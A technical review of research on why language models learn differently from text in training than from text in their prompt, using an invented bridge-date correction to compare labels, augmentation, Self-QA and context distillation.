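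A label that states a document's quality may be less useful than one that identifies its source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with scores for educational quality and with labels for topic and format. With addresses, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The quality scores and topic labels did not noticeably speed up training. One possible reason is that a model can already infer quality and topic from the text, while the address adds new information. If so, a label on a false claim should help most when the claim's wording doesn't show that it is false.

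None of these pretraining studies tested whether a model treats fewer false claims from a bad source as true. They measured how much it stores or how well it does on standard tasks, and a model could improve on both while still treating a hoax site's claims as true.

Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are missing at test time. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial grammars. On short prompts, models trained with labels did worse than models trained without them, because they were less able to infer the type of document from a little text. With longer prompts, they caught up. Users rarely say where their information comes from, and many questions are short, so a model that has learned to judge claims by their labels may be worse at judging unlabeled ones.

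## Why would the same text be weighed differently in the prompt and in training?

The main reason is probably that training rewards a model for predicting the words of a text, and the model can usually do this without working out which statements to believe. When the same text is in the prompt, the model still has access to every word when it answers a question, including the words that withdraw a claim. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations, most of which describe different parts of this difference. Their experiments mostly used new facts presented as true, so they provide only indirect evidence about corrections.

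### The loss can fall without help from the label

Suppose a training text reads "The following is false: the Orvane Bridge opened in 1931", and the model gives the claim, treated as a single unit, a probability of 0.01 after the "false" label. The loss on the claim is then −ln 0.01, or about 4.61 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.69 nats.

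Two different models could produce this result. In one, the claim's probability has risen only after the label and is still 0.01 everywhere else. In the other, it has risen to 0.5 whenever the bridge comes up. Both models have the same loss on the training text, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training produces.

A deliberately simple calculation shows how training on a labelled claim can make the claim more likely even without the label. Let the claim's score be the sum of a fixed starting value, a number for the label and a number for the bridge's name, and let its probability be 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For the probability to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, the score has to rise from about −4.6 to 0. The label and the name are both in the text and get the same gradient, so each contributes half of the rise. Without the label, the score is then −2.3 and the probability is about 0.09, nine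 times what it was before training. If the same label also comes before thousands of other claims, it doesn't help predict this one, so the name has to contribute nearly all of the rise, and the probability without the label ends up close to 0.5. A real network can also learn to respond to the combination of label and name, so the calculation doesn't predict how a real network would behave.

Other training text can change this. Suppose that some unlabelled documents give the true year, 1934. A model that predicts 1931 half the time can give 1934 a probability of at most 0.5, for a loss of at least 0.69. A model that predicts 1931 only after the label might give 1934 a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. This difference would push training toward the second model. So this explanation predicts that a label will limit a claim only if treating the claim as true makes some other training text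 harder to predict.

A partial test comes from Slocum and colleagues, who put a meaningless tag in front of their synthetic documents but not the ordinary web pages mixed in with them. When questions didn't include the tag, the models still believed the false claims, but they mentioned the claims' subjects less often than models trained without the tag. They also lost nearly all of their ability to identify, when asked, what they had recently been trained on.

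The models had therefore tied the habit of bringing up the subject to the tag, but not the belief. The training loss can explain this difference. Bringing up an ALS drug at every opportunity makes a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages, so training on those pages weakens the habit. A false belief about the drug has almost no effect on those predictions, because hardly any of the pages mention it. Consistent with this explanation, the models mentioned the claims more often when the researchers kept the tag but removed the web pages from training.

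The experiment is limited evidence about corrections, because a meaningless tag gives a model no reason to doubt what follows. None of the explanations here would predict one of its results, that belief fell on some tests when the researchers included the tag in the loss.

The experiments on implicit meta-learning fit the prediction better, because their training data did contradict the definitions with the unreliable tag. Both proposed mechanisms, gradient alignment and selective retrieval, require something in the data that rewards discounting those definitions.

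### A trained fact needs the right cue

A model can use a fact in its prompt to answer almost any question, but it often uses a fact in its weights only when the question resembles the text it learned the fact from. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) relates this to an old finding about rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but rushed to the right places when experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty. Psychologists call this latent learning, which means learning something that is irrelevant to the current task but may be useful for a later one. The paper argues that language models mostly fail at it.

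Its main example uses the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", which the model has seen in training.

| Also in the prompt? | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| No | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| Yes | Who taught Aristotle? | Right |
| No | Who taught Aristotle? | Wrong |

In the third case, the question comes after the statement, so attention can link "Aristotle" in the question to "Aristotle" in the statement and retrieve "Plato". The fourth case is the reversal curse. The model has learned the fact and can reverse it when the sentence is in the prompt, but it can't reverse it when the sentence is absent.

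Lampinen and colleagues also found a case of this besides reversal. They trained small models from scratch on codebooks, which work like simple ciphers and assign an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training texts defined a codebook, some used one to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left a few symbol pairs out of the encoded messages, so these pairs appeared only in definitions. The trained model could recite the pairs, and it could encode messages with them if the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition, its accuracy at encoding with them was close to zero.

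Training on thousands of examples of reversal also did not teach the models to reverse a fact from memory. The training data stated 20,000 relations in one direction and 19,800 of them in the other direction too, but accuracy on reversing the remaining 200 was again close to zero.

The researchers then put a relevant training document back into the prompt, together with some irrelevant ones. They chose the relevant document themselves, so the result shows the best that a search system could do. Accuracy on the held-out codes and reversals was then high. Training on more tokens made little difference. Adding only irrelevant documents also made little difference, so the relevant document helped because of what it said, not just because it added text.

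However, retrieval worked well only if the model had also learned from its training data to use its context. When the researchers removed the training documents that stated a relation in both directions, accuracy on the held-out reversals was about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt. With a similar change to the codebook data, accuracy was about 6%. Models have to learn to read a prompt flexibly, and these small models learned to do so from documents where an earlier part helps to predict a later one.

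*Latent learning* allows that models can sometimes use a fact in a new way. When similar things in the training data shared most of their properties, models did fairly well on held-out facts without retrieval, because they could guess from the similarities. Accuracy dropped when the researchers removed these hints. *Language Model Behavior*, a 2023 survey, describes an older example. Seeing "A robin is a bird" during pretraining did not make fill-in-the-blank models more likely to accept "Robins can fly", although fully trained models could make this kind of inference about new words in the prompt.

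### Is the fact missing, or just hard to reach?

A model that gives the wrong answer without the text in its prompt may not have stored the information it needs, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found a clear case of the second problem. They trained a two-layer model on artificial descriptions of 256 subjects with eight attributes each. Patterns in the filler tokens between the subject and the attribute showed which kind of attribute was coming, much as "is located in" suggests a place.

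The model learned to complete these descriptions. The researchers then removed the filler and gave it lists such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". To continue such a list, the model has to identify that every entry gives a country and then recall the country for the last one. Its accuracy was near zero. After fine-tuning on lists about half of the subjects, it could also answer for the other half. Fine-tuning had not taught it those subjects' attributes, so they must already have been in its weights, and the model had learned a new way to retrieve them.

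By contrast, practice at reversing other facts did not enable models to produce the held-out reversals, either in *Latent learning* or in Berglund and colleagues' experiments. At least in those experiments, the models had apparently not stored the reversed facts in a form that they only needed practice to use.

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, found that a prompt can also restore access to knowledge. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, one on facts the model already knew and the other on facts it didn't. On new questions of the same type, the copy trained on familiar facts scored about 40% and the other 28%. Adding help to the prompt at test time, such as worked examples, raised the scores to about 43% and 42%. So the copy trained on unfamiliar facts still had most of the knowledge it had seemed to lack.

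This explanation predicts that asking "When did the Orvane Bridge open?" will bring up one or both dates but not the rejection. The question resembles the sentences that give a date, but it doesn't resemble "That was an error". If the rejection is stored but hard to reach, a question that uses some of the correction's wording should bring it back.

### Text that gives the answer away

The earlier part of a training text can also reduce how much a model learns from the rest. Park and colleagues had models write questions and answers about each of their invented news items. Fine-tuning on these taught the news much better than fine-tuning on the items themselves. But when they put a short exchange containing the news item before each question and answer, the models learned almost nothing that they could use later without the news in the prompt. The researchers call this contextual shadowing.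 They found it at every model size, and also when they replaced the questions and answers with paraphrases of the news or statements of its consequences.

They think it happens because the answer is no longer surprising. The arithmetic of an update supports this. If the model gives a token the probability p, the update pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose, for example, that a model gives the right answer to "What is the addiplication of 3 and 4?" a probability of 0.05 without the definition and 0.95 with it. The push is then proportional to 0.95 without the definition and 0.05 with it, which is only about a twentieth as much. Most of that smaller push may also go into strengthening how the model reads the definition from the prompt, since that is how it got the answer.

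But this is Park and colleagues' interpretation, and the format could also be responsible. In training, a question always followed an exchange about the news, while in the test it came first. The models might have learned to answer only in the longer format. Training with an unrelated news item before each question would distinguish between these explanations, because it would keep the format without revealing the answer.

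If lack of surprise is the cause, it helps explain why labels on false text have so little effect. A fixed label such as "the following is false" becomes predictable after a few repetitions, so its words soon add almost nothing to the loss. But the label doesn't reveal what the false claim is, so the claim is still hard to predict and produces a large update.

The one label that reliably prevented a false belief was an instruction to pretend, which Slocum and colleagues put in the system prompt of their training conversations. It may have worked because the models understood that the false account was a pretence, but shadowing is another possible explanation. The system prompt contained the whole account, which made the answers easy to predict, so shadowing should produce the same result even with no mention of falsehood. The instruction worked less reliably on documents, perhaps because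 a document contains more invented detail than the account that precedes it, which leaves more for the model to learn.

A real correction may suffer from the same effect. If its first sentence gives the right date and the rest works through the consequences, the model can predict much of the rest from that first sentence. Park and colleagues raise this concern about textbooks and scientific papers, which often define a term early and use it throughout.

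### Words that merely occur together

Another possibility is that a model trained on "the Orvane Bridge did not open in 1931" mostly learns to associate the bridge with 1931. If so, the "not" would make little difference, and a text that rejects a claim could strengthen it by repeating it.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in ordinary pretraining. They used four open models with up to 6 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. For each fact, they counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and a possible answer. The largest model, GPT-J, completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with "Google" instead of "Nokia". Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

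In 38% of its errors, GPT-J preferred a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The figure was 95% for the facts whose subject and answer appeared together least. A high figure is expected there, because almost any sensible wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does. The model also had fewer chances to learn those facts. Fine-tuning on facts of the same kind improved accuracy, but accuracy was still linked to how often the subject and answer appeared together, as it was for much larger models such as GPT-4. These results are consistent with learning by association, but they can't show that the model had learned nothing more.

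The experiments of Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, are better evidence, because the researchers wrote the training text themselves. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital city that is famous for some animal. One set of texts stated these facts plainly in ten different wordings, for example "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". After fine-tuning models on these texts, they calculated two ratios:

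comparison ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

If a model has learned the fact, both ratios should be high. The comparison ratio was high, but the negation ratio was close to 1, meaning the models gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "is not" as after "is".

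In the second set of texts, a country's capital appeared alongside it no more often than other cities did. A text about France, for example, would state that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. Because word counts don't help predict "green", the model has to work out that the capital is Paris and then look up the colour of Paris earlier in the text. After training on texts like this, the negation ratio was clearly above 1.

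The models had the same pretraining and took the same test in both cases, so a general weakness with the word "not" can't fully explain the first result. The second set of texts also made the facts more useful. These are the accuracies for Gemma 7B, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Plain statements | Indirect texts |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 95.0 |
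| The same question with answer options | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 36.2 | 81.2 |

The fourth task has only two possible answers, so 55.0 is close to chance and even 68.0 is modest. The difference is large on the other tasks, and it was similar in Llama 3, including the 70-billion-weight version.

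Zhang and colleagues conclude that the plain statements taught mostly word association and the indirect ones taught facts. They also found that the two kinds of learning depended on different layers. When they reset the middle layers to their values before fine-tuning, models trained on plain statements could no longer answer the simple question. Choosing among options depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever texts the model had learned from. But the indirect texts also gave the models practice at recalling a capital without seeing its name, which is close to what several of the tests require. The improvement could therefore come from better access to what the models had learned, as well as from a different kind of knowledge.

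Training must produce more than word association, because models applied the claims from synthetic documents in tasks that looked nothing like the documents, and the "is not" in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' brief experiment had some effect. Association seems most likely to dominate when the training text is short, repetitive and easy to predict without understanding it, as many retractions are.

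### What does a model compute when it reads a prompt?

These explanations mostly concern the lasting effects of training. Other researchers have tried to explain how a model uses the text in its prompt. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two main theories, one describing the process as Bayesian inference and the other as gradient descent.

On the Bayesian theory, the model uses the prompt to infer what kind of text or task it is dealing with, and predicts accordingly:

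p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | kind of text, prompt) · p(kind of text | prompt)

The sum runs over the kinds of text that the model learned about in training. Suppose that a model processing a text about the Orvane Bridge initially gives a 5% probability that the text is a correction notice. The next phrase is "That was an error", which in this example is a hundred times more common at such a point in correction notices than in other texts. The probability that this is a correction notice rises to (0.05 · 100) / (0.05 · 100 + 0.95), or about 84%. In correction notices, the text after the phrase usually relies on the new date, so the model gives more weight to 1934. These numbers are invented, but they show how ordinary training to predict text could teach a model to take account of a retraction in its prompt.

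They also show why the same skill may not carry over to training. Training on a correction notice makes the model better at predicting correction notices, but the theory gives no reason to expect the rejected date to become less likely in a different kind of text, such as an answer to a tourist's question.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, proved a version of the theory for prompts made of number pairs. Behind each prompt is a hidden function from one of several families, such as linear functions. The prompt gives some inputs with their outputs, which include random noise, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. The best possible prediction is the average over all functions that could lie behind the prompt, each weighted by how probable it is given the examples. The model's expected error then splits into two parts:

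error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is how far the trained model falls short of the best possible prediction, and it shrinks as the model trains on more and longer prompts. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible prediction. The part of this uncertainty that comes from not knowing the family of functions shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, so a few examples are enough to identify the type of task.

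The proof also puts a limit on the extra error when test inputs differ from training inputs, and this limit grows in proportion to the difference. This is consistent with the finding that models use a prompt less well when it is full of nonsense names. But the proof covers a model much simpler than a real language model. That model gives every example the same attention and averages the results, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Order is essential in corrections, because "not 1931 but 1934" and "not 1934 but 1931" contain the same words but give different dates as correct. Wakayama and Suzuki point out that prompts whose parts depend on each other may need ordinary, non-uniform attention.

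The other theory began with similar number problems. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) claims that a model's layers carry out something like training steps on a small model inside the larger one, while the larger model's weights stay fixed. According to *Context Collapse*, the evidence came from transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on regression tasks.

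A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output that goes with 3. The inner model is y = w · x, with w = 0 at the start. A gradient step with step size 0.1 changes w by

0.1 · Σ (y − w · x) · x

which is 0.1 · (2 · 1 + 4 · 2) = 1.0. The prediction for 3 is now 3.0. A second step brings w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and a third brings them to 1.75 and 5.25, on the way to the right answer, 6. After the first step, the prediction is a sum of the outputs in the prompt, each weighted by the product of its input with the new input. An attention operation can calculate exactly this kind of sum if it uses the new input as the query, the old inputs as keys and the outputs as values, and leaves out the step that turns the results into shares. *Context Collapse* reports a proof that, for such problems, the best single layer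 performs one step of a refined form of gradient descent, and that several layers can perform one step each.

The reversal experiments show that reading a prompt and fine-tuning on it lead to different answers, which counts against the theory that the two are the same. The theory can be defended by treating the gradient steps as acting on a small inner model, with its own inputs and loss, and not on the weights of the language model. But then it no longer implies that prompts and training should have similar effects, and it needs a further explanation of why the inner learning handles facts more flexibly.

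Another objection is that ordinary language models may not learn from the prompt by gradient descent at all. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that a transformer needs particular weights to carry out such an algorithm, so showing that it *can* do so doesn't show that training produces those weights. The evidence that training does comes from models trained on random regression problems. Two other papers, *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), have reopened the question. A gradient step on a batch of examples adds up their contributions, so their order has no effect. Yet reordering the rules often changed the open models' answers to Bao and colleagues' logic puzzles. This counts only against the simplest version of the theory,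 because the result of taking separate steps on one example after another would depend on their order.

The Bayesian theory describes the answer that the model approaches, and the gradient theory describes a way of calculating it, so both can be true. In linear regression with the usual assumptions about noise, a suitable series of gradient steps comes close to the Bayesian answer. Neither theory yet explains much about how a model decides whether a sentence in its prompt is credible.

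### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations about training are also largely compatible. The loss determines what a model has to learn, and word association and narrow cues are easy ways to reduce the loss. Shadowing follows from the same loss, since text that the model can already predict produces only a small update. A few comparisons would help show which explanation matters most for a given correction.

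| Comparison | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Train on the same sentences about 1931 and 1934, with a "false" label either always on 1931 or placed at random | If the models' answers don't differ, they learned from word counts. If consistent labels produce more answers of 1934, they learned to use the label. |
| After training on a correction, ask for the date either plainly or after a few words from the correction that contain no date | If the added words bring back the rejection, the model had stored it but could not reach it. |
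| Train on answers that follow the relevant news, unrelated news or no news | If only the relevant news prevents learning, the cause is lack of surprise. If both kinds do, the cause is the format. |
| Train on conversations whose system prompt gives a false account, with and without the statement that it is false | If the model drops the claim equally often in both cases, the label was not what prevented the belief. |

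The first comparison is probably the most useful for corrections, because it keeps the words and their frequencies the same and changes only what the label is attached to. It would need many facts, since a model can't learn from one example that the label goes with errors. It should also include some labeled false claims whose true versions appear nowhere in the training data. If the model rejects those claims too, it has learned something general about the label. If it rejects only the claims that other documents contradict, the label may only have helped it distinguish the true version from the false one.

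## Can training be made to work more like reading the prompt?

It largely can, at least for new facts. A developer puts text containing the facts in the model's prompt and records what the model writes, such as rephrasings, conclusions or answers to questions. The developer then trains the model to produce the same output without that text in the prompt. In the best results, models trained this way answered questions about a set of documents roughly as well as models that could look the documents up.

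A model can reverse a comparison that it reads in its prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning often fails to teach it the reversal. The model can learn from its own output because the reversals it writes can be used as training text too.

### Writing out what a text implies

Lampinen and colleagues call this augmentation, which means adding machine-written text to the training data. In local augmentation, a language model receives one sentence at a time and writes rephrasings and anything else that follows from it. The prompt includes worked examples, such as inferring "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". In global augmentation, the model receives the whole training set, then one document from it, and writes what follows from that document given the others. It can therefore combine a fact about gruds in one document with a fact about abmes in another.

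On the invented celebrities, augmentation raised reversal accuracy after fine-tuning from near zero to about the level the model reached when the information was in the prompt. On the dataset of 110 disguised categories, fine-tuning with augmentation often did better than learning from the prompt, although the held-out categories remained hard. Every kind of augmentation helped on this dataset, and the global kind was generally slightly better than the others.

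The result on reversals is less surprising than it looks because the local prompt includes examples of reversals, so the training text now contains the direction being tested. The model may be no better at reversing a fact that nobody has written out in reverse. Augmentation works for the consequences the generating model writes out, and a developer can't be sure that these include the ones users will ask about.

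The method also seems to work better for facts than for procedures. Before each answer in the invented variant of calculus, Lampinen and colleagues added a comment identifying the types of expression involved. With eight training examples, the comments helped when a program wrote them, but not when a language model did. The researchers had not tuned the language model's prompt, so a better one might have worked.

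They also tried sentence splitting, which cuts a document into several training examples. In independent splitting, each sentence becomes its own example. In cumulative splitting, the first example has one sentence, the second has the first two, and so on. Splitting consistently helped when the data was augmented but sometimes hurt when it wasn't. An augmented document states the same fact in several ways, so splitting may keep one version from reducing what the model learns from the next.

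Splitting is risky for corrections, though. "The Orvane Bridge opened in 1931. That was an error." would become two examples, the first of which is a false statement on its own. Cumulative splitting has the same problem, because its first example is also the false sentence alone. A developer who wants to split corrections should first rewrite them so that each claim and its rejection are in the same sentence.

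### Paraphrases, implications and questions

Park and colleagues compared three ways of turning a news item into training text, and used each to produce 1,024 short conversations per item. In the paraphrase protocol, the model is asked ten times in a row to restate the news in new wording. In the implication protocol, it writes paragraphs about what the news would lead to.

In the third protocol, Self-QA, the model is given the news in its prompt and writes ten questions about it. It then answers each question in a separate conversation, with the news again in its prompt and an instruction to act as if it had known the news all along. Each training example keeps only the question and the answer, and the loss is computed only on the answer.

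Paraphrases helped little, implications helped more, and Self-QA worked best. In mathematics and coding, the larger models did almost as well after Self-QA as with the news in the prompt, but a clear gap remained in the other three domains. Self-QA probably worked better than paraphrasing because a paraphrase of the definition of "addiplication" doesn't show anyone using it. A Self-QA example might ask for the addiplication of 2 and 5 and work out (2 + 5) · 5 = 35, the same kind of calculation the test requires.

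Self-QA trains the model to reason about a question and then answer it, which is exactly what the test scores, so its results call for caution. Some of its advantage may come from preserving this habit, which training on bare news items seemed to destroy. A task that isn't a question, such as Slocum and colleagues' request to repair a trading program, would better test whether the model uses the news more widely.

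Park and colleagues also trained each of their six Qwen models on Self-QA data generated by each of the six. Good results required both data from a capable model and a model large enough to learn from that data.

### Matching probabilities instead of words

Context distillation trains a model to give the same probabilities without a text in its prompt as it gives with the text there. These probabilities carry more information than a written answer, which shows the words the model produced but not how probable the alternatives were. Park and colleagues describe Self-QA as a simplified version of context distillation.

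The method needs two copies of the model. The teacher has the text in its prompt and keeps its original weights, while the student has no text and gets trained. Both process the same question and the same answer, and training reduces this loss:

L(θ′) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ p_θ(v | c, q, a₍<ᵢ₎) · log [ p_θ(v | c, q, a₍<ᵢ₎) / p_θ′(v | q, a₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here c is the text to be learned, q is the question, and a₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before token i. N is the number of tokens in the answer, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The teacher's weights are θ, which stay fixed, and the student's are θ′. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when the two are identical.

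Suppose that a model wrongly believes the Orvane Bridge opened in 1931, and treat each date as one token. Without the correction, it gives 1931 a probability of 0.80, 1934 a probability of 0.05, and everything else 0.15. With the correction in its prompt, the figures are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. The divergence is

0.02 · ln(0.02/0.80) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.08 · ln(0.08/0.15) ≈ 2.48

and training reduces it by moving all three of the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. If the correction came from an anonymous comment, the teacher might give 1934 only 0.5 and leave 1931 at 0.4, and the student would learn that division instead. In principle, then, context distillation can transfer how far the model believes a text as well as what the text states. The experiments below measured only whether the facts got through.

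Early work used the method for instructions and style. *Prompt Injection* (2022), whose title now usually refers to a kind of attack, used it to store a fixed prompt in a model's weights. A new prompt has no training data, so a second model generated inputs for it.

Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, applied the method to facts. As a definition, they took the first sentence of a Wikipedia article about something too recent for the model to know, and they had a language model write five short continuations. They then trained the student to match the teacher on the tokens after the new name. Tokens that the definition doesn't affect add nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on the tokens it does affect, which need not appear in the definition. For example, a definition that mentions Bangladesh makes "Dhaka" easier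 to guess.

They measured perplexity on other sentences about the same subjects. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. For GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, perplexity started at 31.0. It fell to 28.5 with ordinary fine-tuning on the definition, to 25.3 with distillation, and to 21.9 with the definition in the prompt. Distillation achieved about three-fifths of the prompt's improvement.

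As a control, the researchers replaced the continuations with ones about unrelated subjects and only put the right name in front. Perplexity still fell to 26.7, so most of what the student learned came from the definition, through the teacher's probabilities, not from the text of the continuations.

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, obtained much stronger results with whole documents. They used about 200 documents from each of four sources, and the model being trained wrote its own questions and answers about them. The table shows the percentage of test questions that Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, answered correctly, out of 1,000 per source. For the last two rows, a search system put the seven most relevant documents in the prompt.

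| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written answers | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| Context distillation | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| Original model with search | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |
| Context distillation with search | 88.5 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 77.8 |

Distillation clearly beat fine-tuning on answers to the same questions and came close to search. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did far worse than either, scoring between about 31% and 63%. But the search system sometimes missed the right document, so the scores in the third row are lower than they would be if the prompt always included it. The model also trained on 30 generated questions about the same documents for every test question, and many of these generated questions probably covered the tested facts. The results are therefore strong evidence that distillation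 stores facts, but weaker evidence that the model can draw new conclusions from them.

The smaller student model did slightly worse on three of the four sources when a larger teacher, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, wrote the answers and supplied the probabilities. Kujanpää and colleagues think this is because some of the student's training then goes toward imitating another model's style.

### Leaving the text in, without a loss on it

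Context-enhanced learning keeps helpful text in the context during training but leaves it out of the loss, so the model learns to predict only the answer. This is like a student solving exercises with a textbook open without trying to memorise the book. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) named the method and formally defined it in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*.

Contextual shadowing suggests that training with helpful text in the prompt should fail, because a model that can always look up the text doesn't need to store its contents. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by randomly leaving out parts of the text. They used an artificial translation task with five steps, each with its own phrasebook of rules for replacing one pair of characters with another. They first trained Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, on many random phrasebooks until it could use any phrasebook in its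 prompt, then trained it on one fixed set.

If 20% of the relevant rules were missing from the phrasebook in each training example, the model learned to translate perfectly without a phrasebook. It needed about a tenth as many examples as a model that trained without phrasebooks. The method failed if the phrasebooks were always complete, if they were wrong, or if the model had skipped the first stage and couldn't use a phrasebook in its prompt. The model stored only the rules whose absence had made its training answers worse. In a simplified mathematical version of the task, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of translation steps if the model trains without phrasebooks, but only polynomially if it trains with them.

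The trained model could use the rules but not recite them. Given the first half of a rule, it completed the rule correctly less often than chance. This is the opposite of the usual problem with fine-tuning, in which a model can repeat a fact but not use it. A model trained on a correction in this way might calculate the bridge's age correctly but be unable to tell a user that an earlier edition was wrong.

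Bornschein and colleagues tested a combination of prompting and fine-tuning that differs from this because its loss also covers the answers in the prompt's worked examples. On 11 language tasks, most with only about 50 examples, the smallest Gemma 2 model averaged 84.3% with this combination, 77.7% with fine-tuning alone and 74.9% with prompting alone. The approach teaches a model to use its prompt better on one task, so the model still needs the prompt.

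### One correction, seven kinds of training example

The invented correction read, "An earlier edition gave 1931 as the year the Orvane Bridge opened. That was an error. The bridge opened in 1934." The table shows what each method might produce from it. The global augmentation example also uses a second invented document, which says the Lenn ferry stopped running in the year the bridge opened.

| Method | In the context, without a loss | What the model learns to predict | Tested on |
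|---|---|---|---|
| Local augmentation | Nothing | "The bridge that opened in 1934 is the Orvane Bridge." | New facts |
| Global augmentation | Nothing | "The Lenn ferry stopped running in 1934." | New facts |
| Paraphrase | A request for news about the bridge | "The Orvane Bridge dates from 1934, not 1931 as an earlier edition had it." | New facts |
| Implication | The same request | "Histories that rely on the earlier edition make the bridge three years too old." | New facts |
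| Self-QA | "How old was the Orvane Bridge in 1950?" | "It opened in 1934, so it was 16." | New facts |
| Context distillation | The same question | The probabilities for each token of that answer when the correction is in the prompt | New facts and false replacements for known facts |
| Context-enhanced learning | The correction, left out of some examples, then the question | "It opened in 1934, so it was 16." | Artificial translation |

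The rejected date appears in the paraphrase but not in the answer about the bridge's age. If training on short statements mostly teaches a model which words go together, as Zhang, Li and Wu's experiments suggest, leaving out 1931 should help. But then the model may not learn that 1931 was rejected. A user with the old edition might ask whether its date is right, and the model would have only the new date to use in its answer. A developer could prepare the model for such questions by including some that mention 1931, with answers that explain the error.

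### Errors, cost and skill

A model that writes its own training data can introduce mistakes. One news item from Park and colleagues was about Salmokiller, a virus that makes raw chicken safe to eat. The Qwen model with 7 billion weights wrote a question about which bacteria the virus targets, which the news doesn't mention. In its answer, it first wrote that the information was missing, referring to "the news provided" despite the instruction not to, and then concluded that the virus targets the bacteria found in raw chicken. In another answer, about a new supersonic jet, it claimed without support from the news that such aircraft need extra water and could strain local supplies. More claims of this kind enter the training data as a model goes further beyond the text.

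Context distillation tolerates errors in the generated answers better than ordinary fine-tuning does, because it uses the words of the answer only as input. If an answer goes wrong halfway, the teacher still has the document in its prompt and can give sensible probabilities for what comes next. Kujanpää and colleagues tested this by generating answers with more randomness, which made them more varied but less accurate. On the Reddit questions, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning fell from 69.8% to 64.1%, while accuracy after distillation rose slightly, from 79.0% to 79.5%. However, if the teacher misinterprets the document, the student learns the same mistake.

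Misunderstanding is a particular concern with negation. A model that often repeats the answer a question excludes, as several did in Yoon and colleagues' tests, could easily misread "the Orvane Bridge did not open in 1931" and write the mistake into its own training data. All of these methods depend on how well the model already reads a prompt. A larger model can sometimes help a weak one by writing its training data. When Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights did this for the version with 3 billion, the smaller model's accuracy on the Reddit questions rose from 65.6% to 69.5%.

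The methods also take a lot of computation to teach a single fact. Kujanpää and colleagues generated about 30,000 questions for some 200 documents and trained the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights for 24 hours on one processor. Global augmentation requires the model to read the whole training set again for every document, so doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples the reading. A correction in the prompt takes a few dozen tokens each time it is used. Training makes sense mainly when a correction has to apply in a very large number of conversations, or when nobody can predict which conversations will need it.

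Distillation is relatively efficient for a training method. Each step takes extra computation because the teacher also has to process the text, but ordinary fine-tuning needed about ten times as many questions to reach the same accuracy.

### The curse of overexposure

Training a fact into a model can make the model worse at using the same fact in its prompt. Park and colleagues call this the curse of overexposure. As the 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the invented world events, it got better at answering questions without the news in its prompt and worse at answering them with it. The problem was common with every kind of fine-tuning they tried. They suspect that training on the same news repeatedly damages whatever the model uses to read its prompt, but the model often recovered with longer training, which doesn't fit permanent damage.

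Kujanpää and colleagues report relevant results, although they did not set out to test this question. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen model was worse than the original at using retrieved documents on all four sources. On Reddit, its score fell from 75.3% to 68.7%. After distillation, it did slightly better than the original on all four. The 14-billion-weight model showed no such loss with either method. So the problem may depend on the model's size and how closely it has to imitate fixed answers.

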